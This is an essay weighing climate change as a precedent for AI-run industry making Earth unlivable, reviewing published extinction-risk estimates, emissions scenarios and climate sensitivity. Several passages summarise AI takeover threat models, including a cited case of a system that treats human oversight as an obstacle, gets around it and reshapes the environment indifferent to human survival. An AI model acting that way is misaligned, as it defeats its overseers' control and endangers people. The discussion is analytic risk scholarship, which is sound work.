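# Climate Change, Human Extinction, and Whether a Survivable Harm Is a Precedent for AI Making Earth Uninhabitable

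## The two claims being compared

Climate change is the warming of the Earth's surface as carbon dioxide and similar gases build up in the air, along with the resulting shifts in rainfall, sea level and living things. Billions of people and many firms and governments contribute to it, though hardly any of them want it. It is the largest harm that uncoordinated actors have done to the planet's habitability. Most researchers who have estimated the risk still think climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone.

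Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar danger. They fear that an economy run by machines could ruin land, water and air until people can no longer live on Earth, without anyone intending it. Climate change is the obvious precedent because it shows that many actors can damage a planet together, but it is an awkward one because people seem likely to survive it.

### Four outcomes

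Discussions of both dangers use words like "catastrophe" and "existential threat" loosely, to refer to at least four different outcomes. An argument that establishes one of these outcomes may not support another.

Great harm is the mildest, though it can still be very bad. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the people then alive, according to figures collected in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that this pandemic and the two world wars barely show on a graph of world population. Researchers have tried to mark the upper end of the range. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper calling for more study of the worst climate outcomes, Kemp, Xu and colleagues call it "decimation" when a tenth of the world's people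 die and a global catastrophe when a quarter do, in both cases with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They admit that these cut-offs are partly arbitrary.

Kemp and colleagues define the collapse of civilisation as political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of capital and of the society's identity. Deaths follow from this breakdown of states and economies. A large nuclear war is the standard example. Smoke from burning cities would block some sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. One modelling team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects less soot and a milder result. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks even such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

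An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts such catastrophes into three kinds: a world without people, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and can never recover, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in some terrible form. As an example of the second kind, Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a disaster could bring civilisation down and ruin the environment so badly that recovery is impossible. A collapse counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Bostrom remarks that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why they would not. Kemp and colleagues object that the notion of existential catastrophe is "deeply ambiguous", because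 it depends on what people value in the long run, and they prefer to study collapse and extinction without it.

Human extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might cause it, though some scholars think a few populations would survive even that. Extinction is hard to cause because people live in so many kinds of places. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

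The difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters for a moral reason and a practical one. The moral reason comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom repeats. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills all of it. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. The practical reason is that whatever kills people in cities and on hot plains may not reach people in the mountains or the far north, so a forecast of billions of deaths falls well short of a forecast of extinction.

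Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which leaves room to argue about whether a planet of thriving machines and no people would count as an extinction. The fear about AI-driven industry concerns people, so the narrower meaning, human beings only, fits it better.

### Direct and indirect risk

A hotter planet could lead to human extinction directly or indirectly. The direct risk is that the changed climate itself kills everyone. *Climate change*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through the three mechanisms most often proposed: heat that bodies cannot stand, rising seas, and the failure of farming. The indirect risk is that climate change worsens something else, such as war or disease, which then causes extinction.

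India and Pakistan, for example, both have nuclear weapons and both claim Kashmir, and some analysts have suggested that water shortages there could help start a war that neither country wants. 80,000 Hours is unsure about this but does not rule it out. Its guide also lists less dramatic indirect risks: mass migration, lower tax revenue for governments, and disputes over technology for deliberately cooling the planet. Kemp and colleagues add that food, financial and political systems could fail at the same time in many countries, and that a society weakened by heat might be unable to recover from a different disaster it would otherwise have survived. 80,000 Hours considers both the direct and indirect risks small, but the indirect risk much larger.

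The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because those who fear AI-driven industry are mostly describing a direct risk, in which the planet stops supporting human life. If climate change led to a nuclear war that killed everyone, the immediate cause would be weapons that governments had built to kill people. Such a war would show how badly politics can fail under stress, but it would be rather poor evidence that the side effects of industry can wipe out humanity on their own.

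### Why carbon dioxide is everybody's problem

Fecht (2021), in *How Exactly Does Carbon Dioxide Cause Global Warming?*, explains the physics with help from the climate scientist Jason Smerdon. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, which carbon dioxide barely absorbs. The ground absorbs it, warms, and emits the energy as infrared radiation, which has a longer wavelength. Nitrogen and oxygen, the main gases in air, let infrared through. A carbon dioxide molecule has three atoms and can bend and stretch in more ways, so it absorbs some of that radiation and sends part of it back down. With more carbon dioxide in the air, less heat escapes and the surface warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, but without the natural greenhouse gases the planet's average temperature would be below freezing. Much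 of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for hundreds of years, so it accumulates.

Carbon dioxide also mixes around the globe, which makes climate change a political problem as well as a physical one. Working Group III of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, observed in an early assessment that smog over a North American city does not directly affect a city in New Zealand. By contrast, no single person or nation can determine how much carbon dioxide the world's air contains. In its Fifth Assessment, in 2014, the IPCC described climate change as a global collective action problem, which people will not solve if each pursues only their own interests.

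Suppose that 200 equal countries share the planet, that burning a certain amount of coal is worth $20 to the country that burns it, and that the emissions do $200 of damage, spread evenly. The country gains $20 and bears $1 of the damage, so it is $19 better off, while the world as a whole loses $180. If all 200 countries reason this way, each gains $20, suffers $200 of damage, and ends up $180 worse off than if nobody had burned the coal. No country has to be stupid or malicious for this to happen. In general, an actor has a reason to emit whenever its gain exceeds its own share of the damage, even if the total damage exceeds that gain and leaves the group worse off.

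Countries are tempted to leave emissions cuts to others, which economists call free-riding. The economist William Nordhaus blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, an early emissions treaty. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he modelled which climate agreements would hold together. Without penalties for staying out, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on non-members were enough to sustain a large coalition. Nordhaus also describes free-riding across time, in which people alive now benefit from cheap energy and later generations bear the harm. Incentives can therefore explain why coordination is weak, and trade penalties could in principle strengthen it, though governments have mostly not adopted them.

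The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from all human sources this year, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Emissions from fossil fuels fell by 0.4 percent, but emissions from land, including deforestation and peat fires, rose by more. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, notes that this makes 2026 the highest year on record. China, the largest emitter, accounts for 32 percent of the fossil total, so carbon dioxide from the other two thirds would keep building up even if China stopped emitting.

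### The claim about AI-driven industry

AI-driven industry means mining, energy, construction and manufacturing run mostly by AI systems and robots, with little need for human workers or customers. In the simplest version of the claim about it, many AI-run firms compete to produce more. None of them wants to hurt people and none is in sole control, but together they use up or poison things that people need and machines do not, until people cannot live on the planet. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where the things that run out include farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. The result would be a side-effect extinction, an unintended result of activity aimed at something else.

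A better-known fear involves a single AI. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that an AI much smarter than people, with aims that nobody chose, would remake the world to get more sunlight and more computers, and people would die as ants die when a skyscraper is built. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar case, in which a system treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and alters the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive.

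Both stories involve indifference, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ in whether any one actor could stop the damage. In one, a single AI that has seized power could stop it but has no wish to. In the other, many firms compete, and one that cared about people and held back would change very little, because its rivals would take its place. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not be enough, and that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself, a difficulty that climate negotiations also face.

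Climate change is therefore a possible precedent for the claim about many firms, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one AI could take over the world. The last step is the same in both AI scenarios, which require an industry large enough to make the Earth unlivable.

The two claims rest on very different kinds of evidence. The podcast's host suggested to Soares that climate scientists have data and models, while people worried about AI offer theoretical arguments. Soares granted that there are no comparable statistics. He replied that we should expect machines able to automate science and technology to transform the world as human industry did, and that the burden of proof lies with those who say it will go fine. That seems a fair reason to expect large changes, but it doesn't show whether they would be large enough to cause extinction.

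### The comparison in five steps

Set out as an argument, the shape that the two cases might share looks like this:

1. Many actors pursue their own gain, and none of them controls the total.
2. What they do damages something that everyone shares, and each bears only a small part of the damage it causes.
3. Laws and agreements are too weak, or come too late, to stop the damage.
4. The planet changes physically.
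5. The change goes on until nobody can live there, and everyone dies.

Climate change fits steps 1 and 2 closely. Step 3 fits less well than pessimists tend to assume, because coordination and cheaper technology have slowed the damage, though they haven't stopped it. The Global Carbon Project calculates that less than four years of emissions at the current rate would use up the remaining allowance for keeping warming to 1.5°C, which is a failure of coordination. But it also finds that total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before, and that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand.

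Step 4 has happened. The air now holds 54 percent more carbon dioxide than before the industrial age, and more than at any time in at least 3 million years. But "a changed planet" could mean anything from a world two degrees warmer, where billions of people go on living, to one like Venus. We can therefore conclude very little about step 5 from the fact that people have changed the planet.

Step 5 has not happened, and most people who have estimated the odds do not expect it to. The climate case is unfinished, so the precedent consists of four observable steps and a forecast that the fifth will not follow. For AI-driven industry, all five steps are forecasts, because no existing industry depends so little on people.

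Step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4 only if nothing halts the damage before it becomes lethal everywhere. People draw opposite lessons about that premise from the climate record. Some doubt it because the best-documented case of many actors damaging a planet together looks set to stop well short of extinction, so they think a prediction that the next case will end in extinction needs strong evidence beyond the climate record. Others see the record as a warning, because humans reached step 4 even though they need a livable planet, and machines might not need one.

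## Published estimates of extinction risk from climate change

Both lessons rely on a forecast that climate change will not kill everyone, but few people have estimated the probability that it will. The best-known estimates of the direct risk range from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 1,000,000. All of them are judgements, because we have no record of other industrial civilisations that heated their planets from which to calculate how often they died out.

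There is better evidence about natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. That survival is little reassurance about dangers that people have only recently created.

### Who has given a number

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave the estimate that others argue with, a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His estimate for nuclear war was the same. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) that his estimates were subjective, order-of-magnitude ones and that nothing in the book would compel a reader to accept them. He gave numbers anyway because a word like "serious" can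 describe both a one-in-a-million danger, such as dying on a drive to the shops, and a far larger one.

In the same interview, Ord also estimated the risk from climate change as a "risk factor", which corresponds to the indirect risk. He asked how much lower the total existential risk over the century would be if climate change stopped being an issue. His very rough guess was between 0.1 and 1 percent.

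John Halstead's 2022 report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*, gives much lower figures. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that above 1 in 1,000. Halstead helped to set up a fund for climate charities and wants governments to spend more on the problem, so his low numbers are unlikely to come from indifference to climate change.

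The 80,000 Hours problem profile *Could climate change lead to the end of civilisation?* gives an even lower guess for the direct risk, less than 1 in 1,000,000, and a guess of about 1 in 10,000 for the indirect risk.

The most official assessment gives no numerical probability of extinction. The US Congress ordered a study of global catastrophic and existential risks in 2022, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They concluded that there is a "low, but not zero" probability that the warming now projected for 2050 or 2100 threatens civilisation or human existence worldwide. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of extinction causes also gives no climate figure of its own. He reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk very low, and he thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork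 in Ord's estimates.

| Source | Climate figure | Outcome | Period | Method | Same source on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Personal judgement after reviewing the science | 1 in 10 |
| Ord, interview with Wiblin and colleagues | 0.1 to 1 percent | Addition to total existential risk | This century | Very rough guess | No matching figure |
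| Halstead, direct | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Extinction | All time | Several models | About 4 percent by 2100, from a survey he cites |
| Halstead, indirect | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe | None stated | Model of war between major powers | As above |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Extinction | None stated | Guess after reviewing worst cases | No figure, but ranked above climate |
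| 80,000 Hours, indirect | About 1 in 10,000 | Contribution to other existential risks | None stated | Scaled up from the direct figure | As above |
| Willis and colleagues | "Low, but not zero" | Global threat to civilisation or human existence | Warming projected for 2050 or 2100 | Review of published studies | "Deeply uncertain" |

The people who produced the estimates in this table know one another's work. Ord was an adviser to 80,000 Hours and a trustee from its founding, and MacAskill's conclusion draws on Halstead's research. All of them are longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. Their agreement that the risk is small is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among unconnected people would be. Longtermists have a strong reason to look hard for extinction risks, which makes their low climate figures more credible, but 80,000 Hours also uses its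 figures to steer readers towards careers working on other problems.

### How they arrived at the numbers

Halstead estimates the indirect risk by tracing how climate change could damage farming in poorer countries, leading to civil conflict that draws states into war with each other. Such wars would threaten human survival mainly if they involved the major powers, which have the most destructive weapons.

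Each link looks fairly weak to Halstead. Scholars of civil conflict agree that climate has so far mattered much less than economic development and state strength, although they disagree strongly about the future. Few researchers have studied whether climate change causes wars between states. Halstead finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thinks it could more plausibly play a larger role in a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he expects other causes to matter much more there too.

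He warns that such a model can create false precision and fix a bad number in readers' minds, because there is essentially no literature on many of its inputs. He still prefers it to a purely verbal judgement, because people who refuse to give numbers also have opinions about the size of the risk, and a model lets critics identify the step they reject.

For the direct risk, 80,000 Hours considered the most extreme warming that seemed possible and concluded that none of heat, rising seas or failing harvests could then kill everyone. The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is a guess at the chance that temperatures go far enough beyond this to cause extinction. Even in the worst 1 percent of scenarios, 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is extremely unlikely to cause more than a billion early deaths, and it expects such deaths to be spread over about a century.

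The 80,000 Hours estimate of indirect risk has much weaker support. The organisation guessed that the direct risk was 1 in 1,000,000, assumed that the indirect risk was at most a few orders of magnitude higher, and settled on 1 in 10,000. But the size of a direct risk is very weak evidence about the size of an indirect one. An economic depression, for example, cannot kill everyone by itself, but it could help cause a world war. The calculation therefore gives people who suspect that climate change is a serious cause of instability no reason to change their minds.

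Willis and colleagues did not build their study around probabilities, for two reasons. The evidence on many of the dangers they covered is too sparse, and structured interviews with experts would not make up for that. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, for instance, run from negligible to more than 80 percent. The study also compared asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, which arise in such different ways that a single scale would, in their view, obscure more than it showed.

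So they traced how climate change could become a global catastrophe and identified four possibilities: a rapid return to fossil fuels, a climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists now think, ice sheets or ecosystems that fail at lower temperatures than expected, and several harms that occur together and worsen each other. They concluded that existing evidence makes some of these unlikely and that the rest are highly uncertain.

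Willis and colleagues also compared projected deaths with the threshold that Kemp and colleagues use for a global catastrophe, the loss of a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people. One projection they cite has climate change causing 529,000 deaths a year by 2050. A century at that rate would bring about 53 million deaths, less than 1 percent of the people now alive, though the rate could rise as the planet warms. Willis and colleagues found no published study suggesting that a single climate disaster could kill a quarter of humanity, and no evidence of an indirect mechanism, such as a collapse of global food supplies, that would do so. Kemp and colleagues think researchers have hardly looked for such risks, and if they are right, the lack of evidence is less reassuring.

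### Comparing like with like

Ord's 1 in 1,000 is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Other people often repeat it as an estimate of extinction risk. Even the host who interviewed him about his book introduced his estimates as chances of human extinction. His figure for extinction alone can't be higher than 1 in 1,000 and is presumably lower.

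Differing definitions add to the confusion. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the US law behind the RAND study defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Lists of global catastrophic risks use a lower threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* includes catastrophic climate change, but the foundation's threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the world's population, so inclusion on the list is not evidence that anyone expects extinction.

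The periods also differ. Halstead's direct figure covers all time and Ord's covers a century, but the difference is smaller than it seems because Ord dates a catastrophe from the moment when people can no longer prevent it. If emissions in this century made a collapse in 2400 unavoidable, he would count that as a catastrophe of this century. His estimate therefore includes much of the later harm that Halstead's covers.

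Ord's estimates also allowed for people responding to danger. He put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and thought it would be about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly ignored the risks. The climate figure in his table therefore doesn't estimate the risk if governments gave up on the climate.

After these adjustments, the estimates still differ widely. On the direct risk, Ord's figure is at least 100 times Halstead's and more than 1,000 times that of 80,000 Hours. Ord was estimating a broader outcome, but that probably explains only part of the gap. On the indirect risk, his guess is 100 to 1,000 times Halstead's best guess and 10 to 100 times the figure from 80,000 Hours. They had all read much the same science and disagree mainly about how much to allow for what scientists have missed.

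### Allowing for the unknown

Ord began his research expecting to show fairly clearly that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. He knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and he thought large parts of the Earth would stay habitable even under extreme warming. Most of his 1 in 1,000 estimate comes from the possibility that something not in the models would cause either outcome.

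He had hoped the distant past would settle the question, since the Earth has been much hotter than it is now. But the continents were sometimes joined then, which changes how the atmosphere behaves, and today's warming may be faster than any before. The record of ancient temperatures is too coarse to confirm this, because the measurements can be many thousands of years apart. Humans have lived through large swings in climate, but only between today's temperatures and colder ones.

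Ord's best example of an overlooked mechanism is nuclear winter. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, and people worried early on that they could end the world, but scientists did not work out until 1982 and 1983 that smoke from burning cities might block the sun. Ord thinks it was reasonable to fear the bomb in the 1950s, even though nobody had yet found the mechanism that posed the greatest threat.

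80,000 Hours takes nearly the opposite view, that unknowns should mostly cancel out, because an overlooked process might cool the planet as easily as warm it. It relies on the IPCC's work on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. Estimates of climate sensitivity draw on several separate lines of evidence, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

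This is a good argument about the average temperature to expect, but a weaker one about extinction. Errors that cancel out on average still leave a range of outcomes, and the risk of extinction lies entirely at the bad end of that range. The argument is also about how hot the planet gets, whereas Ord worries about what the heat might do, and sensitivity estimates are little help in predicting that. 80,000 Hours concedes that rainfall and sea level are much harder to predict than temperature, though it doubts that surprises in either would raise the direct risk.

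ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's climate figure as too high, and Ord's own account of the figure is open to that criticism. If Halstead's models are right about the known mechanisms, at least 99 percent of Ord's figure has to come from mechanisms nobody has identified. There is then no basis for choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Ord could reply that 1 in 1,000 is a modest allowance for error. It amounts to supposing that if scientists studied a thousand planetary changes of this size and found no route to extinction in any of them, they would be wrong about one.

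We cannot currently determine by observation which side is right. Given this dispute, Ord's number seems a reasonable expression of caution but rather poor evidence that the danger is that large. Critics of high estimates for AI have used the same weakness in their arguments, which a later section discusses.

### Why Ord thinks the risk has fallen

Nearly four years after his book came out, Ord explained in *The Precipice Revisited* why he had become less worried about climate change. He split the problem into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. The outlook on the first two had improved.

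Many of the direst predictions had assumed that emissions would follow the worst of four standard scenarios. Ord judged it clear that the world was instead heading somewhere between the two lowest. This was disappointing for anyone who had hoped for faster cuts, but the worst cases, which accounted for most of the existential risk, had become less likely.

When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and it had barely changed in forty years. The IPCC gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value was in that range, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was above 4.5°C. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 percent chance that the true value is below 5°C. Very good and very bad outcomes have both become less likely, but only the very bad ones matter much for existential risk.

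Ord points out that these are different kinds of good news. Emissions look lower partly because people acted, which reduced the danger. The climate's sensitivity didn't change, but scientists discovered that the worst values were less likely than they had feared.

It is difficult to say how far his estimate of 1 in 1,000 should drop. A cooler future reduces the risk from unknown mechanisms that operate only in extreme heat. It does less to reduce the risk from one that would operate at 3°C, because his third question, about damage, remains open despite progress on emissions and sensitivity.

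### The same sources on AI

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10, a hundred times his estimate for climate change. He described it to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two guesses: a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future.

Halstead cites a 2017 survey of hundreds of leading AI researchers, whose median answers implied about a 4 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. That is 4,000 times his best guess for the indirect risk from climate change. The ratio is not very meaningful, since it compares the opinions of AI researchers with one climate analyst's model.

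Researchers have surveyed experts much more about extinction risk from AI than from climate change. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on how the question was framed, gave at least a 10 percent probability to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI. He also cites a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes, who put the total risk of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent and attributed most of it to emerging or future technologies. He cites no comparable survey on extinction from climate change.

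Everyone in the table who compares the two dangers thinks AI is the larger one, but their comparisons don't measure the danger from AI-driven industry. Ord's two guesses cover outcomes in which people lose control of their future, whether or not the planet stays livable. Surveys of AI researchers also combine many possible routes to disaster, including engineered diseases and war. None of these sources separately estimates the chance of extinction as a side effect of industry, so it would be a mistake to quote Ord's 1 in 10 as that chance.

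The AI figures are also based on much less evidence than the climate figures. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is or what its consequences would be, and little rigorous modelling of either.

### What young people believe

Many members of the public are far more pessimistic than these writers. Hilton (2022), in *Problem Profile*, reports a May and June 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, split evenly across ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil, the Philippines, France and the United States. Asked about climate change, 55.7 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed".

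"Doomed" might mean that everyone will die, that civilisation will collapse, or that life will get much worse and governments won't prevent it. Agreeing with a bleak sentence is also different from giving odds, so this result isn't a forecast of extinction by more than half of young people. Still, someone who takes the sentence literally is claiming far more than the specialists' estimates support. Even the top of Ord's range for the indirect risk, 1 percent, leaves about a 99 percent chance that climate change does not contribute to an existential catastrophe this century.

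Scientific assessments use the term "existential risk" for particular places and species. Willis and colleagues note that the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming does not identify climate change as an existential risk to humanity, but its Sixth Assessment applies the term to cases such as small island states. They think some human populations will likely suffer catastrophic or even existential losses, especially if governments do little to manage the risk.

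## How hot fossil fuels could make the planet

The low estimates of direct risk depend on the claim that burning fossil fuels can heat the planet a great deal but not without limit. If the claim is right, the limit would hold even if governments stopped cooperating on climate, because it comes from the amount of fuel in the ground and how the atmosphere sheds heat.

### Where current policies lead

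The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of what countries have promised on climate and what they are doing. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the latest edition, released in October 2026, summarises its main projections. Current policies would lead to as much as 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. In the most optimistic case, countries would meet all their pledges and net-zero targets, and warming would be 2.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives a figure of 2.6°C for existing national pledges.

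These projections had been improving. The previous edition lowered projected warming under current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C, and under pledges to between 2.3 and 2.5°C, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch research agency PBL. Rogelj attributes this year's worsening mainly to the United States reversing its climate policies.

UNEP also concluded that the world will inevitably pass 1.5°C soon. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century before declining. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's own summary, reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, but 124 increased theirs, and the increases were four times as large as the cuts. According to the same summary, five more years of emissions at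 the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

### The highest pathway for the next IPCC assessment

Climate modellers cannot predict what governments and firms will do, so they run their models on a few agreed pathways for future emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the pathways that will inform the next IPCC assessment, expected in 2028 or 2029 (Utrecht University, *New global emission scenarios*). The highest pathway, called High, is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back their present climate policies, and carbon dioxide emissions reach 55 billion tonnes a year in 2100.

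Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new pathways through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The High pathway led to 3.3°C of warming in 2100 (range 2.6 to 4.4°C). The top pathways in the previous three rounds of modelling all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C. In the most recent of those, emissions climbed to about 126 billion tonnes a year. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider that implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower.

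Climate policy explains only part of the drop in projected warming. The old top pathway is about 1.7°C hotter in 2100 than the path the world is now on, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress. The rest arises because the old pathway was a worst case that was never very likely, although people often treated it as a forecast.

Warming also continues after 2100. Under the High scenario, Hausfather finds about a 60 percent chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and a 20 percent chance of passing 5°C. If today's policies continue, the chance of reaching 4°C is only about 3 percent by 2100, but it rises to 25 percent by 2150 and eventually to about half if emissions continue after that. The figures for 2100 therefore deserve less weight than they usually get in judging whether climate change could ever cause extinction.

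Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement, assign no probabilities, and accept that the future could fall outside their range. They also leave out the effects of climate change on society, which matters most on the hottest pathways, where the damage would be greatest. Their economic assumptions are fairly modest too. In most of the new pathways, income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25 percent lower than in the older versions, so the new pathways probably don't cover the kind of AI-driven boom that some forecasters expect.

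### How strongly the climate responds

The same emissions could produce quite different amounts of warming, depending on climate sensitivity. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same number of degrees. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), then

eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280),

where 280 ppm is the approximate level before industry. With a sensitivity of 3°C, which is the usual central estimate, 560 ppm eventually leads to 3°C of warming and 1,120 ppm to 6°C. With a sensitivity of 5°C, 1,120 ppm leads to 10°C. The more fuel people burn, the more an error in S matters.

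The word "eventual" matters because oceans warm slowly. *Climate sensitivity*, a post by the blogger justdean, describes a standard experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year and doubles after 70 years. By then the surface has warmed by only about 1.4 to 2.2°C, because the deep ocean has barely begun to warm.

The IPCC's narrower range of 2.5 to 4°C reassured Ord, but the research behind it found high values more likely than that range suggests. In an account on the website Skeptical Science, scientists who combined several independent lines of evidence in 2020 give a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C. They put the chance of a value above 4.5°C at 6 to 18 percent, depending on their assumptions.

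Much higher values now look very unlikely. Modellers who varied the uncertain parts of their models once obtained some sensitivities above 10°C. But Goldblatt and Watson (2012) point out in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that such values conflict with the record of past climates and came from model versions that simulated today's climate poorly.

Research in 2026 has not settled the remaining disagreement about climate sensitivity. Sensitivity is likely higher than expected, according to a January report described in Carbon Pulse's *Earth’s GHG sensitivity likely higher than thought, worsening climate risks, warns report* (2026). But justdean cites a 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues that lowers the central estimate slightly, to about 2.8°C. Hausfather's calculations allow for values from 2.0 to 5.1°C, so they already include a fairly sensitive climate.

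### Burning everything

Halstead estimates that if governments abandoned climate policy and people burned all the fossil fuel they could reach, the planet would most likely warm by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of warming by more than 9.5°C.

Those figures depend on how much fuel people could recover. Some researchers have assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remain in the ground, mostly as coal. Halstead objects that much of it can't be extracted, and cites estimates that people could recover 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. By comparison, people released about 0.43 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and cement between 1750 and 2017.

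UNEP's rule of thumb, 0.1°C of warming for every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, provides a rough check on the 7°C figure. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon would produce about 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By UNEP's rule, that would add 5.5°C to the nearly 1.5°C of warming that has already happened, for a total of about 7°C. The rule may not hold exactly over such a large range, but the agreement gives the figure some support. At the current rate of emissions, burning that much carbon would take about 275 years.

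Halstead finds it hard to come up with a plausible scenario in which people burn all the fossil fuels. Coal companies would need much better extraction technology, which rarely comes up in current discussions of energy, and progress in clean energy would have to slow dramatically even though clean energy already has a lot of government support. His worst case is therefore best read as an upper limit on the warming fossil fuels could cause, which the world is unlikely to approach.

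The amount of fuel also limits how much carbon dioxide can build up in the air. Each part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide contains about 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon, and the air now holds about 430 ppm. The table shows the concentration each amount of fuel would produce if all its carbon stayed in the air. Oceans and plants absorb a large share, so actual concentrations would be lower.

| Carbon burned from now on | Carbon dioxide released | Upper limit on concentration |
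|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tonnes (low estimate of recoverable fuel) | 3.7 trillion tonnes | About 900 ppm |
| 3 trillion tonnes (high estimate of recoverable fuel) | 11 trillion tonnes | About 1,800 ppm |
| 5 trillion tonnes (older assumption) | 18 trillion tonnes | About 2,800 ppm |
| 10 trillion tonnes (highest older assumption) | 37 trillion tonnes | About 5,100 ppm |

Warming of 7°C or 9.5°C would be very dangerous and long-lasting. Halstead notes that carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to its natural level unless people remove it. But the oceans would remain at these temperatures. Fossil fuels could sterilise the planet only if they triggered self-sustaining warming.

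### How a runaway greenhouse works

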